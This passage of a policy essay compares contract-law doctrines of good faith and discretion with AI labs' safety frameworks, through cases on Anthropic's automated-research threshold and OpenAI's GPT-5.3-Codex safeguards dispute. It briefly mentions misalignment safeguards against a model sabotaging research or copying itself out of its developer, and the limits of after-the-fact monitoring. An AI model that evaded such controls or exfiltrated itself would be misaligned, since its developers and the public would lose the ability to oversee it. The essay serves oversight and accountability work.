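This is good evidence of what Anthropic's current leaders are willing to give up, but little evidence of what they have to do next time. They would also have kept their commitment that they "would strongly consider pausing" if they had thought hard about a pause in November and then released the models anyway. The creditor in *Strong v. Sheffield* waited two years, and the court still found that he had promised nothing. In the Maryland case, an employer had kept the right to revoke its arbitration policy at any time. It had never used that right, but Battaglia still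 held that its promise to arbitrate was illusory. A future chief executive of Anthropic, or the current one in a closer race, could consider a pause just as strongly and decide against it.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presents the company's recent measures as voluntary first steps "which we hope to formalize over time".

The announcement contained some statements that Anthropic could break. If it began pretraining the model after four weeks, it would contradict its stated minimum of six. Few outsiders could tell, because a training run, unlike a general release, can start without the public knowing. The evaluators Anthropic has begun to embed in the company, with employee-like access, might be able to tell. The delay may also last longer if Anthropic isn't satisfied with its progress by January, but Anthropic itself decides whether it is satisfied.

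Anthropic also said it would try waiting 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research meant to make later models more capable. Using such a model for that research on the tenth day would break the commitment, but Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier and calls the arrangement experimental. Nolan reported that Amodei proposes a much longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, for the industry as a whole.

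### What a non-binding goal can still do

A company may take a public goal seriously even if missing it has no legal consequences. Amodei thinks reputation strongly influences AI companies. When recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the media. He has an obvious interest in this account and gives no figures for it, but it is plausible because AI companies compete hard for a small number of researchers.

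Published goals can also change what happens inside a company. Anthropic calls its roadmap a "forcing function" for work that needs several teams and may conflict with commercial priorities. A security team that needs engineers, for example, can point to a goal the company has announced. All full-time employees receive the roadmap, so many people could notice if the company quietly dropped a goal. A company can also set harder goals if missing one doesn't break a promise. If every goal were a guarantee, its lawyers would probably cut any that it wasn't already sure of achieving.

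The weeks before the November pause offer some support for this view. Nolan reported that several prominent safety researchers had broken with Anthropic, and that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters outside its San Francisco headquarters called for a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more capable successors. Nolan presents the proposed waiting periods as an attempt to address such concerns. Amodei called the training delay proactive, and the timing alone doesn't show how much the critics contributed to it. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, but one morning's trading is weak evidence of how investors would react to a year-long pause.

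Reputational pressure is most effective when people can see a company's lapses. If Anthropic misses a dated roadmap goal, a journalist can report it, a recruit can ask about it in an interview, and an employee can raise it at a staff meeting, even though the goal has no legal force. The journalist and the recruit will probably never find out if Anthropic's leaders reject a pause after considering it for five minutes.

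## How courts tell honest discretion from dishonest discretion

Some promises bind a lab only if its own committee finds that a model is dangerous. The lab is less likely to break such a promise by releasing a model it has found dangerous than to find that the model isn't dangerous. The committee may reach that conclusion because the evidence supports it or because the launch is in two weeks, and the public announcement would read the same in both cases.

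Courts in the United States, England and Canada have used different tests to tell honest uses of discretion from dishonest ones. Some ask what the decision-maker believed or what it used its power for. Others ask how it reached the decision, or whether the decision itself was defensible.

### Two theories of good faith

American judges apply the duty of good faith more readily than they define it. Posner (1991), in *Market Street Associates Limited Partnership v. Frey*, found the Wisconsin cases on the duty "cryptic as to its meaning though emphatic about its existence". He drew on two law professors, Robert Summers and Steven Burton, whose accounts of good faith are still the main ones.

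Summers argued in 1968 that good faith has no meaning of its own and that judges use the phrase to rule out various kinds of bad faith. These kinds have little in common, and include evading the spirit of a deal, slacking off, refusing to cooperate, and abusing a power to decide whether the other side has met its obligations. In a new case, a judge compares the conduct with what earlier judges condemned. Courts can add to the list of condemned conduct as companies invent new evasions, but the list offers little guidance when a company is the first to try one.

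Burton proposed in 1980 that each side gives up some opportunities by making a contract, and that a party acts in bad faith when it uses its discretion to take one of them back. The drug company from the earlier example gave up the chance to keep its $50 million if the drug was ready for human trials, but it could still withhold payment if the drug wasn't ready. If it refuses to pay for a drug it thinks is ready, it is taking back the chance it gave up.

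The lab that made the invented commitment on biological weapons also gave up an opportunity, that of releasing a model that significantly helps novices without first trying to block that help. The opportunity was worth money, because blocking takes staff and delays sales. The lab kept the freedom to release a model whose help is insignificant. On Burton's account, a committee acts in good faith if it clears a model because novices learned little from it, and in bad faith if it clears the same model because the sales team needs the launch, even if it publishes the same reasons in both cases.

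The opportunities a lab gave up depend on the rest of its document. The invented commitment has an exception for rivals' models, so the lab never gave up the chance to match a less careful competitor. Anthropic gave up that chance when it pledged to hold back models it could not make safe, and openly took it back when it dropped the pledge in February 2026. Burton's test does not cover an opportunity that a lab has reclaimed by changing its text.

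It is also harder to establish what a lab gave up than what a business gave up. When two companies negotiate a contract, the drafts and the price show what each was paying for. A lab writes its framework alone, so an outsider has to reconstruct the bargain from the text and from what the lab told recruits, customers and lawmakers about it.

### Proving what someone knew

In 1968 the retailer J.C. Penney sold some properties to General Electric's pension trust and leased them back for 25 years. Under paragraph 34 of the lease, the tenant could ask the trust to finance improvements costing at least $250,000, and the trust had to give the request reasonable consideration. If negotiations failed, the tenant could buy the property back for roughly the original price plus 6% a year. By 1988 a partnership called Market Street Associates had taken over the lease on one of the properties, a Milwaukee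 shopping centre. The price under the lease formula was about $1 million, and the trust was asking for $3 million.

William Orenstein, who ran the partnership, asked the trust to finance a $2 million building but didn't mention paragraph 34. The trust turned him down because the project was too small to interest it. Orenstein wrote back that he was sorry and was talking to other lenders. Five weeks later he claimed the right to buy at the formula price.

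Orenstein had followed the words of the lease, and Posner held that good faith doesn't require candour, since a buyer may profit from knowing the market better than the seller. But good faith doesn't allow one side to deliberately exploit the other's oversight about its own contractual rights. Posner called that "sharp dealing" and compared it to theft, because it produces nothing and forces everyone to spend money guarding against it. Orenstein had therefore acted in bad faith if he was counting on the trust's ignorance of paragraph 34, but not if he thought the trust knew about it or would look it up. The lower court had ruled against him without a trial, and Posner sent the case back for one.

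The trial judge settled the question largely from the dates on the letters. On 16 August Orenstein asked a second time, now for finance "pursuant to the lease". On 17 August he received the trust's rejection of his first request, which showed him that the trust had overlooked the clause. His letter of 22 August gave the trust every reason to think the matter closed. Judge Harlington Wood (1994), in the second *Market Street Associates Limited Partnership v. Frey*, upheld the finding that Orenstein had meant to trick the trust, and the partnership lost its bargain. Orenstein admitted only that the trust's ignorance had occurred to him. The court inferred his intent from what he knew on each date and what he wrote next. An investigator with a lab's dated test results and messages could reason the same way.

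Posner thought that good faith matters more as a contract ages, because circumstances move further from what the parties foresaw. This happens much faster with safety frameworks than with leases.

In *Bhasin v. Hrynew* (2014), the Supreme Court of Canada made honesty a duty under every contract. Harish Bhasin sold education savings plans for Can-Am under a contract that renewed automatically every three years unless one side gave six months' notice. Can-Am wanted to merge his agency into a competitor's, and, as PCK's *SCC Recognizes an Organizing Principle of Good Faith in Contract Law* recounts, it acted dishonestly in using the non-renewal clause to bring that about. Can-Am had the right to give notice, but it lost because it had misled Bhasin about its intentions. It had to pay him $87,000, the value of the business he could otherwise have kept.

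The Supreme Court of Canada extended the rule in *C.M. Callow Inc. v. Zollinger* (2020). A client had knowingly led its winter maintenance contractor to believe that their agreement would continue, then ended it with the ten days' notice the agreement required. The court held that the client had breached the agreement even though it gave the correct notice.

The duty is narrow. As the law firm McMillan points out, it doesn't require anyone to disclose information or give up an advantage. A lab under such a duty could stay silent about a worrying test, but it could not publish a statement that its tests raised no serious concerns if the people who approved the statement knew otherwise. An honesty rule is therefore more useful when the lab also has to give reasons, because the rule then applies to each reason.

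### What the power was for

Honesty was not in dispute in *Wastech Services Ltd. v. Greater Vancouver Sewerage and Drainage District*, which the Supreme Court of Canada decided in 2021. Wastech hauled rubbish to three sites for Metro, the public body responsible for Vancouver-area waste disposal. Wastech's pay depended on which site Metro chose, and the contract gave Metro "absolute discretion" over that choice. In 2011 Metro moved waste from a distant site to a nearer one, and Wastech fell well short of its target profit. An arbitrator awarded Wastech compensation, but the courts overturned the award.

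The Supreme Court held that even absolute discretion has limits, and that the parties cannot agree to remove them. A party breaks the contract if it uses its discretion in a way "unconnected to the purpose for which the contract granted discretion". The contract gave Metro discretion so that it could run the system efficiently and cheaply, and Metro had used it for that purpose. Wastech's loss could help to show that Metro had misused its discretion, but was not enough on its own to prove it.

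The judges took this approach partly to avoid examining motives. They cited Burton, but his theory concerns why a party made its choice, and the court mostly asked whether the purpose of the discretion allowed that choice. A self-interested decision can pass this test. Metro's did, because saving Metro money was part of that purpose.

A safety committee's power to decide whether a model could help with a biological weapon, by contrast, is not meant to save the lab money. If the framework says the power is for judging danger on current evidence, a decision made to protect a launch date is outside that purpose. But if the framework says the committee should weigh safety against the benefits of release, the launch date may be a legitimate consideration. How well an outsider can apply the purpose test therefore depends on how clearly the framework states the purpose.

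The court also gave a rough guide to how much discretion a decision-maker has. If the matter is easy to measure, such as whether a machine works, the range of acceptable decisions is narrow. If it involves taste or personal judgement, the range is wider. Deciding what counts as "significant help" involves a good deal of personal judgement, so the range there is fairly wide.

### A disappearance at sea

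English courts have built similar limits case by case. According to Foxton's *Controlling contractual discretions* (2018), they have established since the early 1990s that a party must use contractual discretion honestly, and not arbitrarily or perversely. The leading case is the UK Supreme Court's *Braganza v BP Shipping Limited and another* (2015).

Renford Braganza, chief engineer of an oil tanker that BP managed, disappeared in the North Atlantic on 11 May 2009. His contract provided a death benefit unless, "in the opinion of the Company or its insurers", his death resulted from his own wilful act. A BP team investigated the disappearance to see whether the company could improve its systems. The team listed six factors that pointed to suicide and called suicide the most likely explanation. A BP manager read the report, made no inquiries of his own, and refused to pay Braganza's widow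 the benefit.

Braganza's widow won by three votes to two. All five judges agreed that a court should not decide for itself how her husband died. It should review BP's decision roughly as it would review a government official's, but with particular care because BP had a conflict of interest and far more power than the family. The review has two parts, and a company can fail either one.

The first part concerns the process: BP had to consider the relevant matters, leave out irrelevant ones and reason from the evidence to its conclusion. The majority held that it had failed to do this. The manager had relied on a report written for another purpose. He had not kept in mind that suicide is inherently unlikely, so he needed strong evidence to find it. The six factors were "straws in the wind", and he should have weighed them against Braganza's normal behaviour that night, his concern about the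 weather, and his Catholic faith. The lack of evidence for an accident proved little, because a careless fall might leave none.

The second part is about the outcome. The court decides whether a reasonable employer that had considered everything properly could have concluded that Braganza killed himself. The Court of Appeal had thought so, and the two dissenting judges agreed that the evidence was strong enough. BP lost because of how its manager had reached that conclusion, even though several senior judges found the conclusion itself defensible.

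The word "reasonable" is ambiguous here. Lord Sumption, quoted in St John's Chambers' *Rationality Reasonableness and Abuse* (2018), distinguished reasonableness, which judges the result from outside, from rationality, which applies "a minimum objective standard to the relevant person's mental processes". In *Wastech*, "reasonable" meant connected to the purpose of the discretion. A lab that promises to act when its committee "reasonably concludes" something could mean any of these, and should say which.

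The majority in *Braganza* required strong evidence of suicide because suicide was improbable, and expressly not because the finding had serious consequences. If most models are harmless, a lab could use that reasoning to demand stronger evidence that a model is dangerous than that it is safe. This is the wrong way round when a mistake could kill many people, so a framework has to correct for it explicitly.

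The other detail is what happens when the decider doesn't know. If BP had said it was unable to form an opinion, the widow would have received her money. In the invented commitment, the lab has to act only if its committee concludes that the model could give significant help, so the launch can go ahead if the committee is undecided.

Later English judges have applied *Braganza* cautiously. Travers Smith's *Braganza 10 years on* describes a "lukewarm reception" in cases between commercial parties and continuing doubt about which powers count as discretion. If a contract gives a party an absolute right, such as a right to end the agreement, a court may decline to review how the party used it. Burges Salmon's *Time to decide how to exercise contractual discretion* mentions a judge who saw no basis for the *Braganza* duty in a mortgage lending dispute, partly because the field has its own protections.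 Employees get more help from the case than businesses do. The public is closer to the employee's position because it negotiated nothing with the labs.

### Delaware and the words on the page

Delaware's judges give more weight to what the parties wrote. In *DV Realty Advisors LLC v. Policemen's Annuity and Benefit Fund of Chicago* (Holland, 2013), five public pension funds owned 95.1% of a property partnership and wanted to remove its manager. Their agreement let them do so without cause if they determined "in good faith" that removal was necessary for the partnership's best interest. The manager had delivered one year's audited accounts 173 days late and the next year's more than 300 days late.

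The agreement didn't define good faith, so the lower court borrowed a definition from the Uniform Commercial Code, a set of rules on sales and other commercial dealings that most states have adopted. It requires a party to be honest and to observe reasonable commercial standards. Delaware's Supreme Court upheld the removal but rejected that definition, because the parties could have written it into their agreement and hadn't. Holland called the right standard "purely subjective" and, like Summers, defined good faith by its opposite. The funds would fail this standard only if their decision was "so far beyond the bounds of reasonable judgment" that bad faith seemed the only explanation.

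Under this test, the result of the decision matters only as evidence of what the funds believed. A foolish decision is acceptable if it is sincere. Holland distinguished an earlier case in which the agreement referred to what a manager "reasonably believed". Adding the word "reasonably" to a contract can therefore change the test from whether the decider sincerely believed the conclusion (an honesty standard) to whether a reasonable decider could have reached it (a reasonableness standard).

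An honesty standard doesn't protect a manager who deliberately ignores his duty to consider the question, because he has formed no sincere belief. Potter Anderson's *Allen v. Encore Energy Partners, L.P.* summarises a decision from the month before, in which the same court accepted that a challenger could win by showing such conscious disregard.

The lower court in *DV Realty* also ruled that the pension funds, which had brought the case, had to prove their own good faith. Requiring a lab to prove its good faith would matter greatly, because almost all the evidence about its decisions is inside the company.

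A company can try to go further and reserve "sole discretion". *Miller v. HCP & Company* (Glasscock, 2018) concerned the sale of a company that provided services to people with autism. An investment firm, HCP, controlled the company's board. Under the owners' agreement, HCP would receive roughly 90% of the first $30 million from any sale and nothing more until other owners had received millions, so it had little reason to hold out for a higher price. The agreement gave the board sole discretion over how to sell, as long as the buyer was an outsider, and the owners had waived the stricter duties of loyalty that managers normally owe.

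According to a co-founder's complaint, HCP's managers backed a $31 million offer and gave the others five days to find competing bids. The buyer raised its offer to $43 million, and the board accepted, although another firm had valued the company at $50 million to $60 million. The co-founder asked the court to read a duty to hold an open sale into the owners' agreement. Glasscock refused because HCP's incentive was obvious from the agreement and the owners had signed it anyway, so he saw no gap for a court to fill.

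Delaware's Supreme Court upheld the result later in 2018, but not all of the reasoning. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2018) reported that the Supreme Court thought the duty of good faith did apply to the sale, and that the claim might have survived if the co-founder had argued it differently. "Sole discretion" therefore makes a Delaware claim harder to win but doesn't put the decision beyond review. Glasscock's point about the obvious incentive would also carry less weight against the public, who can see that a lab profits from clearing its own models but never signed an agreement accepting that.

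### One launch, four tests

The lab with the invented commitment is due to launch a model on 24 March. It has run two tests, using harmless procedures in place of dangerous ones. In a written exercise, 40 novices who planned the procedure with the model's help scored 61% on average, while 40 others with only the internet scored 38%. In a laboratory pilot with twelve novices, which the lab ran only to check that its instructions were clear, three of the six with the model finished the procedure, compared with one of the six without it.

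On 9 March a biologist on the safety team writes a memo warning that the pilot is too small to reassure anyone. She is right, because even if the model made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would appear by chance about 27% of the time. She asks for a full trial, which would take six weeks.

The Safety Committee meets for an hour on 12 March. Its members own shares in the lab. They see both results but not the memo, which the chair left out because he thought it too technical. They note that the pilot found no statistically significant difference, decide that the model's help is not "significant", and approve the launch. Every member believes that the help is not significant. None of them realises that they would have asked how many people took part if the pilot had threatened the launch.

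| Test | What an outsider must prove | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| State of mind | The committee did not believe its conclusion | Private messages, interviews, a dated account of who knew what |
| Purpose | The committee used its power for something other than judging danger | The framework's stated purpose, meeting papers, contacts with the sales team |
| Process | The committee missed something important or reasoned badly | The papers it saw, the papers it didn't see, the minutes |
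| Outcome | No reasonable committee could have reached this conclusion | The full test results and an independent view of what they mean |

An investigator who looks for dishonesty will find none. A message reading "we all know this one is over the line" would prove it, but nobody sent one because nobody thought it. The chair held back the memo for a bad reason that he sincerely accepted. If he had held it back because he feared its effect, the case would resemble Orenstein's silence about paragraph 34. An honesty standard cannot catch self-deception, because people who have fooled themselves are telling the truth about what they believe.

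The purpose test works little better. The committee's members think they were judging danger, and their minutes discuss only biology. The launch date affected how closely they examined the pilot, but the reasons they gave don't show this. A slide on launch revenue in their papers would be strong evidence that they had used their power for the wrong purpose.

The committee fails on process for much the same reasons as BP. It relied on a study that the lab had designed for another purpose. It treated a lack of proof that the model helps as proof that it doesn't. It never saw the memo, which was the most relevant document the lab had. An investigator who can get the memo can show all this without knowing what anyone was thinking.

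The lab can easily fix the process, though, without becoming more open to bad news. Next time, the chair includes the memo, the committee discusses it for ten minutes, and the same people reach the same conclusion. The minutes record that members considered the memo carefully and found it unpersuasive. A reviewer can spot a missing document much more easily than one the committee read but gave too little weight.

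The outcome test depends only on whether the evidence could support the conclusion, not on the members' sincerity or their minutes, so a committee that has deceived itself badly enough will fail it. This committee would probably pass, since some experts would call a 23-point gain in planning significant, while others would reply that planning was never the hard part. But self-deception is most likely in close cases like this one, because the evidence can support either conclusion.

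The outcome would be different if the lab's framework had defined "significant" help, for example as novices with the model scoring at least 20 points higher on the written exercise than novices with only the internet. The committee's conclusion would then contradict the lab's own results, even if its members sincerely believed it.

A series of decisions can also expose a bias that no single decision reveals. Suppose a lab's committee faces eight close calls, each of which could fairly have gone either way, and clears the model every time. If the calls were independent, an unbiased committee would do that only once in 256 such runs. But they may not be independent, because a committee that has honestly settled a hard question once will tend to settle it the same way again. A lab might also take three or four years to face eight close calls, and by then it would have long since released the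 models.

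## Deciding that a danger threshold has been reached

A safety committee that has to act only if it finds a model dangerous is much like a buyer who has to pay only if the goods satisfy him. In contract law, a satisfaction clause is a term that makes a duty depend on one party's satisfaction. In both cases, the party that decides saves money if it finds that the condition has not been met.

### A shopping centre and a factory wall

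A Californian developer named Mattei planned a shopping centre and agreed to buy the land next door from Hopper for $57,500. He paid a $1,000 deposit and had 120 days to complete the purchase. Because he didn't want the land without tenants, the deal depended on a brokerage firm obtaining leases "satisfactory to the purchaser". Hopper backed out before the 120 days were up. Mattei found his tenants and offered the rest of the money, but Hopper argued that Mattei had never committed himself, since he could have called any leases unsatisfactory.

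California's Supreme Court sided with Mattei in *Mattei v. Hopper* (1958). He had to judge the leases in good faith, so he would have broken his promise by rejecting leases that actually satisfied him. That duty made his promise binding, unlike the promise in *Strong v. Sheffield*, which let the creditor sue whenever he liked.

The court also said that the person deciding usually has to be reasonable if a clause concerns commercial quality or whether a machine works, but only has to be honest if it concerns taste or personal judgement. Leases are a commercial matter, but the court required only honesty from Mattei, because judging a lease involves too many factors for a jury to say which leases a reasonable developer would accept.

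The court reached the opposite result in *Morin Building Products v. Baystone Construction* (1983). General Motors was extending a factory in Indiana, and its contractor, Baystone, hired Morin to put up aluminium walls. The contract gave General Motors the final say on "artistic effect" and on whether the work was first class. The finish looked uneven in bright sunlight from a sharp angle. General Motors rejected the walls, so Baystone replaced them and refused to pay Morin the $23,000 it still owed.

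Posner, who later wrote the first *Market Street* opinion, upheld a jury's verdict for Morin. The building was a factory and the contract called for unpainted aluminium, so he doubted that the two companies had meant Morin's pay to depend on somebody's taste. He explained that courts add a requirement of reasonableness to approximate what the parties would have agreed to, not to protect the weaker side. Courts leave that requirement out when there is no objective standard to apply, as with a commissioned portrait.

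Under Section 228 of the Restatement, courts should prefer to read a satisfaction clause as requiring reasonable satisfaction when they can practicably determine whether a reasonable person in the decider's position would be satisfied. A contract can still require only honesty, but the wording must be clear.

Like the judgement about Mattei's leases, a technical safety judgement draws on many pieces of evidence that no formula combines. But whether a model can help a novice make a weapon doesn't depend on the committee's tastes, and other specialists can examine the same evidence. A reasonableness standard is therefore practicable if those specialists get access.

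The two cases also differ in who is harmed by a mistake. If Mattei had turned down good leases, he would have lost his own shopping centre, which gave him a reason to judge carefully. A lab that wrongly clears a model keeps the revenue, while the public bears most of the risk. It is hard to imagine the public agreeing to rely on the lab's sincerity alone. Reasonableness is therefore the better standard for technical findings, although it still leaves the lab plenty of discretion when reasonable experts disagree.

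### When AI research counts as automated

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is the most carefully defined trigger of this kind, yet applying it still takes considerable judgement. Anthropic considers the threshold met "if we determine" that either of two conditions holds. The first is that its models could do the work of all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that AI progress has accelerated dramatically, probably because AI is automating AI research.

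For the pace condition to be met, Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress in overall AI capabilities at double the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to research. That pace must also be double the fastest rate it has seen without such contributions over at least three generations of models. It must be "plausible" that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. Even greater acceleration must also seem likely if the trend continues.

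Anthropic defines doubling the rate of progress as making two normal years' progress in one. In its example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so the effective scale of training grows 9×. Two normal years compound to 81× (9 × 9), so a year at double the rate must bring 81× growth rather than 18×.

This is a demanding test for AI tools. Tools that help only with algorithms would have to triple the pace of algorithmic progress to double the pace overall. If computing power still grew 3× in the year, reaching 81× would require algorithms to become 27× more efficient, a gain that normally takes three years (3 × 3 × 3). Anthropic warns that doubling researchers' productivity wouldn't necessarily double the rate of progress.

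Anthropic reworded the threshold twice within about three months. In April 2026 it made "some substantive changes" to match its original intent. The July revision excluded speed-ups from AI that other factors cancel out. Suppose progress would have fallen to half its historical best without AI, but AI tools restore it to that level. The tools have doubled the pace, but the threshold isn't met because progress is no faster than its historical best.

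The July wording took effect on July 8, a week before the date on which Anthropic's August Risk Report assessed its models. An outsider would want to know whether those models would have met the threshold under the June wording. The answer might be reassuring, since Anthropic declared the narrower threshold met four months later, but the company should still have to give it.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows how close the decision on those July models was. METR saw a private version of the Risk Report and other unpublished data. It agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models were low but thought it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic had written that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of 2, while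 METR calculated from the private report's own figures that the factor was 1.97. In Anthropic's example, a factor of 1.97 means growth of about 76× in a year, compared with 81× for a factor of 2. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed.

Anthropic's decision in July would pass a reasonableness standard because informed outsiders mostly agreed with it, though they would probably also have accepted the opposite decision.

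### Two answers in two days

In September Anthropic still saw nothing unusual. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the test report published alongside the model, the company judged that the model's effect on its research was "in line with current trends". By then it was preparing to sell shares to the public, which meant describing its risks to investors in a prospectus. Zinner compared the successive versions, and his quotations show the company's position changing within about two weeks:

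- On 26 October Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration in its development until afterwards.
- On 2 November it added that this had already happened to it in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
- On 9 November it published the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest model. It did not consider that the model met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".
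- On 10 November it told investors that it had determined that the threshold was met, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It was not relying on what it had observed from current models.

Zinner argues that the last two statements can both be true, though they appear to conflict, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns where the company's research is heading.

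The policy's wording supports him. The pace condition concerns the speed of progress across models, and Anthropic can meet it by expecting a doubling that hasn't happened yet. A company can consistently believe that its current model doesn't double the pace but that its next few models will. Nobody claims that Anthropic has met the replacement condition. Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to replacing its researchers, and METR (2026), which tested the model before release, also thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research, though METR was uncertain.

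But someone who read only the system card would reasonably have concluded that Anthropic had not reached its threshold, and a day later the company told investors that it had. If Anthropic's leaders had already made the determination by 9 November, the statement in the card was true but left out the more important fact. If they made it overnight, the card was only out of date. Outsiders can't tell which happened without knowing when the leaders decided. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

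The policy also has a gap. Several of Anthropic's duties, including one to obtain outside review, concern "highly capable" models, and a model is highly capable "if we conclude that it crosses the threshold". The pace condition can be met without any particular model crossing a threshold, so one could read the November determination as making all of Anthropic's leading models highly capable, or none of them. Anthropic told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications". It updated its policy page on 2 December, but the page still listed the July text as the current version.

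Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thought that Anthropic should have counted Mythos 5.2 as triggering the threshold, and pointed to an estimate that METR had published a few days earlier. He summarises that estimate in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). It put recent progress at roughly twice the rate from March 2024 to October 2025, mostly because of AI, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times. Applied to Anthropic's example, that range means growth of between 17× and 729× a year, which covers everything from a modest speed-up to one far beyond the threshold. METR's baseline may also differ from the one in Anthropic's policy. Mowshowitz therefore has good grounds for saying that Anthropic could have found the pace condition met on observed progress, but not for saying that it had to.

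The words "or expect" matter because a lab that waited to observe a doubling might recognise it too late to prepare. Benchmarks measure finished models, so a faster trend shows up only months after the research that caused it. But a forecast is much harder to check than a measurement. According to Zinner, Anthropic didn't say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and that the material it could not share included forecasts for future models.

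Anthropic said those redactions protect information that could speed up its competitors. That is plausible, and a lab hiding a danger would be unlikely to announce that it had met its own threshold. But disclosing a risk in a prospectus also protects a company against investors who later complain that they weren't told, so the announcement isn't purely a matter of candour. For the public, the trigger works much like the lease clause in *Mattei*. Anthropic has announced whether it is satisfied, but almost nobody outside the company can tell whether a reasonable company would be.

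### "In conjunction with"

OpenAI had a dispute in February 2026 over a trigger with a different fault. The company agreed that its new model had to count as dangerous but denied that this required one of the safeguards in its framework.

The model was GPT-5.3-Codex, which writes software and can work on long tasks by itself. OpenAI measured its hacking skills with three sets of tests. It matched its predecessor on professional hacking contests, exploited flaws in web applications slightly more consistently (90% against 87%), and broke into 12 of 15 simulated networks, compared with 8 for its predecessor. It was the first model to pass OpenAI's mark on all three.

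OpenAI considered passing all three tests necessary but not sufficient for its High level in cybersecurity, because the simulated networks lacked the active defenders and clutter of real ones. An outside firm, Irregular, found that the model solved none of the challenges in one of the firm's benchmarks, which tests multi-stage attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that the company had no definitive evidence that the model was at the High level but was treating it as High because it could not rule that out.

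At that level, OpenAI's framework requires protections against misuse and, for "large-scale internal deployment" (wide use inside the company), safeguards against misalignment as well. These guard against the model itself, for example in case it tries to sabotage research or copy itself out of the company.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without the misalignment safeguards. The group argued that this also broke SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their published frameworks (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It had written in the system card that it "recently realized" the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It explained that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that combine High cyber capability with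 long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, answered that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. Each side can find some support in the text.

OpenAI's best evidence is the framework's phrase "in conjunction with". It appears in the column that describes risks, where OpenAI explains that a model with both High cyber skills and long-range autonomy might get past OpenAI's controls. The next column lists "risk-specific" safeguards. If the misalignment safeguards exist to deal with that risk, it makes some sense to require them only when the risk is present.

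But the requirement doesn't mention autonomy. The same column does contain other conditions, such as "for external deployment", so the drafters knew how to limit a safeguard. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI lists a model's "lack of autonomous capability" among the claims it can use to argue that its misalignment safeguards are sufficient. This suggests that a lab employee who thought a model lacked autonomy was supposed to make that case in a safeguards report, with its evidence and limitations, but OpenAI treated the same belief as a reason the report wasn't needed.

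The Midas Project's reading is therefore the more natural one, though OpenAI's is not absurd. If The Midas Project was right, OpenAI had to improve its monitoring or limit the model's use inside the company. OpenAI was monitoring its staff's use of the model only after the fact, and it conceded that such monitoring would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal use.

The evidence about autonomy was also thin. OpenAI admitted it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and was relying on substitutes. A spokesperson said the model had not shown long-range autonomy on those substitutes and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. The Midas Project pointed out that an older and weaker OpenAI model had already topped international benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

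OpenAI treated doubt in opposite ways in the same document. It assumed the model had dangerous hacking skills because it could not rule them out, but it assumed the model lacked long-range autonomy, which it could not properly measure.

The California Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. OpenAI promised to make its meaning explicit in a future version of the framework, but it had not finished the rewrite when it assessed Astra about seven months later.

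### Reading unclear words against their author

If the framework had been a contract, OpenAI's use of the word "ambiguous" might have hurt its case. When a term has two reasonable meanings, courts generally prefer the one that works against the party that wrote it. This rule appears in Section 206 of the Restatement and in California's Civil Code. The reasoning is that the writer could have made the term clearer, and may even have left it unclear on purpose. For example, an insurer that wants to exclude flood damage can write "flood" in the policy, while the customer can only accept or reject the wording.

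The reason for the rule applies more strongly to labs than to most companies, because a lab writes its framework alone. The rule would also encourage labs to look for unclear passages early. A lab that clarifies a passage in the same document that announces a new model already knows which reading suits it. Under the rule, OpenAI would have lost the benefit of the doubt in February, but could have kept it by clarifying the text in, say, the previous autumn, when no launch depended on the answer.

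Several things limit the rule's usefulness here:

- Since most frameworks aren't contracts, the rule would probably matter only if a state sued under SB 53. The state would be seeking a penalty, and a court may be reluctant to penalise a company for choosing the wrong one of two reasonable readings.
- Courts normally turn to the rule late, after they have looked at the context and purpose of the words. OpenAI could still argue that its risk column settles the meaning.
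- The rule helps with ambiguity but does little about vagueness. "In conjunction with" gave a court two readings to choose between. "Significant help" has no second reading, only a blurred edge.

The labs' own policies instead let insiders settle unclear cases. If it is unclear whether OpenAI's framework covers a model, the Safety Advisory Group makes the final decision. Anthropic gives its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, the job of "making judgment calls on policy interpretation". Somebody has to make these decisions from day to day, but a lab could still promise to follow the more protective reading until it has published a correction. Outsiders could easily check that promise, because they can compare two readings of a public sentence without seeing any test results.

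### Who carries the doubt

A lab rarely knows whether a model has crossed a threshold, so the wording of the trigger matters most when the evidence is mixed. Four wordings cover most of the possibilities.

If a commitment applies only when "we conclude" that a threshold has been reached, the public bears the risk of uncertainty, because the lab can carry on while its committee is undecided. Anyone who challenges the lab has to show what the committee really thought. Adding "reasonably", as in the invented commitment, helps only when any reasonable committee would have been persuaded.

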